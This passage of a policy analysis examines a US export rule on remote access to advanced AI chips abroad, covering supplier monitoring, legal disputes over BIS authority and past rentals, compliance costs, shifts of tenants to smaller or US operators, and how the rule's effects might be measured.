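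Legal 500 describes a duty to keep monitoring after the sale, because a supplier or operator that later learns of a restricted use may have to notify BIS and seek permission. An operator can monitor use through its tenant records. A chip maker has much less information, since even a service such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is designed to show where a chip is, and the tenant's name has to come from another source.

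### Megaspeed and the limits of suspicion

Press reports about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, illustrate how a government's suspicions may differ from what a supplier can find out. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), repeating a TechCrunch account, reports that the US government had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the public list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods.

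This is a second-hand report about the government's intentions. It contains no finding by a court or by BIS that Megaspeed broke the law, and no evidence about who used its chips. Even a listing would be an administrative decision, which officials can base on unpublished information.

Before any such press report, a supplier in this position could look up a buyer's registered owners, compare the size of the order with the buyer's known business and ask who would rent the machines, but it could not see intelligence reports. Once the press reports that officials are suspicious, the supplier has a reason to ask for more information, such as the names and owners of all the large tenants. It still has no proof, and dropping the customer may punish an honest company for a rumour.

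Under the November rule, BIS can tell a supplier privately that sales to a named customer or destination need a licence, without proving its case in public. The supplier then can't claim ignorance. This lets officials act on information that the supplier could not obtain. The customer has little opportunity to respond, because it may not know that BIS has contacted its supplier.

### Disputes over authority and past rentals

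For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500 traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that export law controls goods, software and technology, and that a cloud company sends the user none of these.

BIS now presents the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. A Chinese company already needed a licence to buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary, and renting them gives it much the same computing power. Legally, BIS relies on its control over the hardware, because the chip is still American technology subject to US export law, and a change in what the chip is used for counts as a new transfer.

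WilmerHale doubts that this settles the matter. In its view, BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies, which goes beyond controlling the chip. It also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 Act to remote access through cloud computing. That request is some evidence that BIS thought it lacked the power, though BIS may instead have wanted Congress to confirm a power that it expected to be challenged.

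The bill had some support in both parties but had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one doesn't pass before early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The 2018 Act also exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual court review of agency rules, so a judge may not consider the question until a company contests a penalty.

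Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale take as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. China hawks in Congress welcomed it. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman, John Moolenaar, called it an important step towards keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands". His support shows that a new law might find backers, but courts would judge the rule on the authority BIS has now.

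The most contentious passage applies to past exports. A 2023 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now states that this wording has always covered exports to a data centre where such a company is the main remote user. On that reading, a supplier that sent chips to a data centre in Malaysia in 2024 without a licence broke the law if it knew that one Chinese tenant would use 60% of the compute. BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves.

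Many companies understood the law differently, with some reason. The 2009 and 2014 opinions favoured their reading, and BIS had said in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce certain restrictions on computing services for China. Another BIS document, summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, dates the headquarters test to November 2023 but describes it as a rule about exporting chips to the companies it covers. This supports BIS's claim that the test is old, but gives little support to the claim that it always covered renting. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past projects "contestable".

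Because of this dispute, an operator that reports a 2024 rental gives BIS evidence of what may not have been a violation, while one that keeps quiet could face harsher treatment later if BIS turns out to be right. The operators with the best records of who rented what have the most to disclose, and the new checks depend on those records.

### Costs, and where the tenants may go

Law firms describe several kinds of expense but give no figures. Operators have to measure restricted access across all their sites, trace their customers' owners and renegotiate contracts that don't require anyone to answer questions, and some will lose large tenants. Katten warns companies that finance data centres as well as those that run them, because a borrower's main source of income may need a licence by February.

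The rule will probably harm some honest tenants. A small operator with one Chinese-owned tenant has to learn how to count aggregate TPP and document the owner. Refusing anyone with a Chinese shareholder may be cheaper, even though that excludes companies the rule doesn't cover. BIS's presumption makes refusal more likely, because BIS treats an unanswered question about a tenant as knowledge of a restricted use, and an operator can avoid that risk by refusing the tenant.

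There is some evidence that demand moved to Southeast Asia after earlier controls. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among importers of advanced American AI chips as BIS tightened its limits on sales to China. Operators in these countries built data centres to rent computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because companies everywhere were building data centres, and import figures don't show who rented the chips.

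National Law Review concludes that the rule as written doesn't cover computing power rented in the United States, because chips in an American data centre have never left the country. A Chinese company that needs a licence to use 800 H100s in Osaka might therefore not need one under this rule to use 8,000 in Texas, though sanctions, other laws or the provider's own policy could still stop it. American cloud companies have better records than most, but the 2024 proposal that would have required them to identify such a customer and its owners remains unfinished.

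Tenants may also move to small operators. Renting 700 chips from each of three unlinked companies is less convenient than renting 2,100 from one, because it requires more management and the connections are slower. If these drawbacks are modest, the rule will favour operators too small to reach the threshold and perhaps too small to have a compliance department. Chinese companies can also use chips designed and made in China, which the rule does not cover if they contain no controlled American technology.

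The five-country licence gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in buying equipment, which would also help them win ordinary local customers. A Malaysian-owned data centre needs a licence for every shipment of advanced chips, while an American-owned competitor can receive them as long as the supplier reports each month. Both still need a licence to provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP.

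BIS has tried to discourage countries from becoming the next place where controls are easy to evade. It will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export law. This is a sensible response if the threat is credible, because evaders can move to whichever country is laxest. However, an honest operator could lose access to chips because other operators in its country were careless.

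### Copied models and laws abroad

None of this deals directly with distillation, because BIS counts chips, and a company that copies Claude or GPT through false accounts is buying the model's answers. The AI Diffusion Rule also included a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The November rule removes this control, which would have applied to copies of the model itself and would not have stopped someone from collecting its answers.

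The preamble might cover some cases indirectly, because computing power counts as "for" a restricted company when a data centre's customer supplies that company with models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also mentions models that others train or supply. If a developer runs its model in a foreign data centre and knowingly serves a large Chinese company, the data centre may need a licence. It may not need one if the developer is serving a network of 5,000 false accounts, because the developer doesn't know who is behind them and their requests might occupy far fewer than 758 chips.

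In April, Michael Kratsios promised to hold foreign distillers accountable. One option is sanctions. The government could add a company to the Entity List, which would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but officials would first have to establish which company controlled the accounts. Several of the accused companies already have difficulty buying the best American chips, so a listing would affect them less than it would affect a company that could buy freely.

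The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop or use AI, but it doesn't require cloud companies to find out who owns their customers. China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require services that generate text, images or sound to verify users' real identities, for instance by phone number or identity card. This identifies the person using the service, but it would reveal little about a foreign parent company, which the American rule is designed to find.

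Malaysia may soon collect more useful information about chips. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then compare the two figures. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 2,000 declared GPUs should need about 2.8 megawatts, so a reading of 7 megawatts would call for an explanation. Even matching figures would not identify the tenants, so officials would still have to ask who they are.

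### Before and after February 2027

At the start of December 2026, the rule had been in force for less than two weeks. Existing tenants could still use their chips while operators applied for licences, so an operator that intended to comply fully might look the same from outside as one that intended to do nothing. No one yet knew how many licences BIS would grant, how many tenants would lose service, or how often suppliers would refuse a sale because an operator didn't answer.

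The number of licences will be informative only if BIS also publishes how many applications it received and how much computing power they covered. Ten approvals for 800 chips each would have a different effect from one approval for Tencent's 15,000. Few applications could mean that operators had dropped their Chinese tenants, split them up or ignored the rule.

False refusals will be especially hard to detect. A company that loses its machines because a distant shareholder lives in Shanghai may rent elsewhere, and the operator has no reason to report the mistake. Researchers could send data centres pairs of matching enquiries from lawful companies, where the only difference is that one company has a small Chinese shareholder. If they ran the test before and after the February deadline, they could also measure whether operators were asking about owners more often.

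Trade figures will be available sooner, but they will be hard to interpret. If Malaysia's imports of AI chips fall in 2027, the cause could be the checks on tenants, the separate licence for shipments to Malaysia, or a general shortage of chips. Countries outside the group of five, such as Japan, would make a better comparison, because the checks on tenants were introduced there without a new licence for every shipment.
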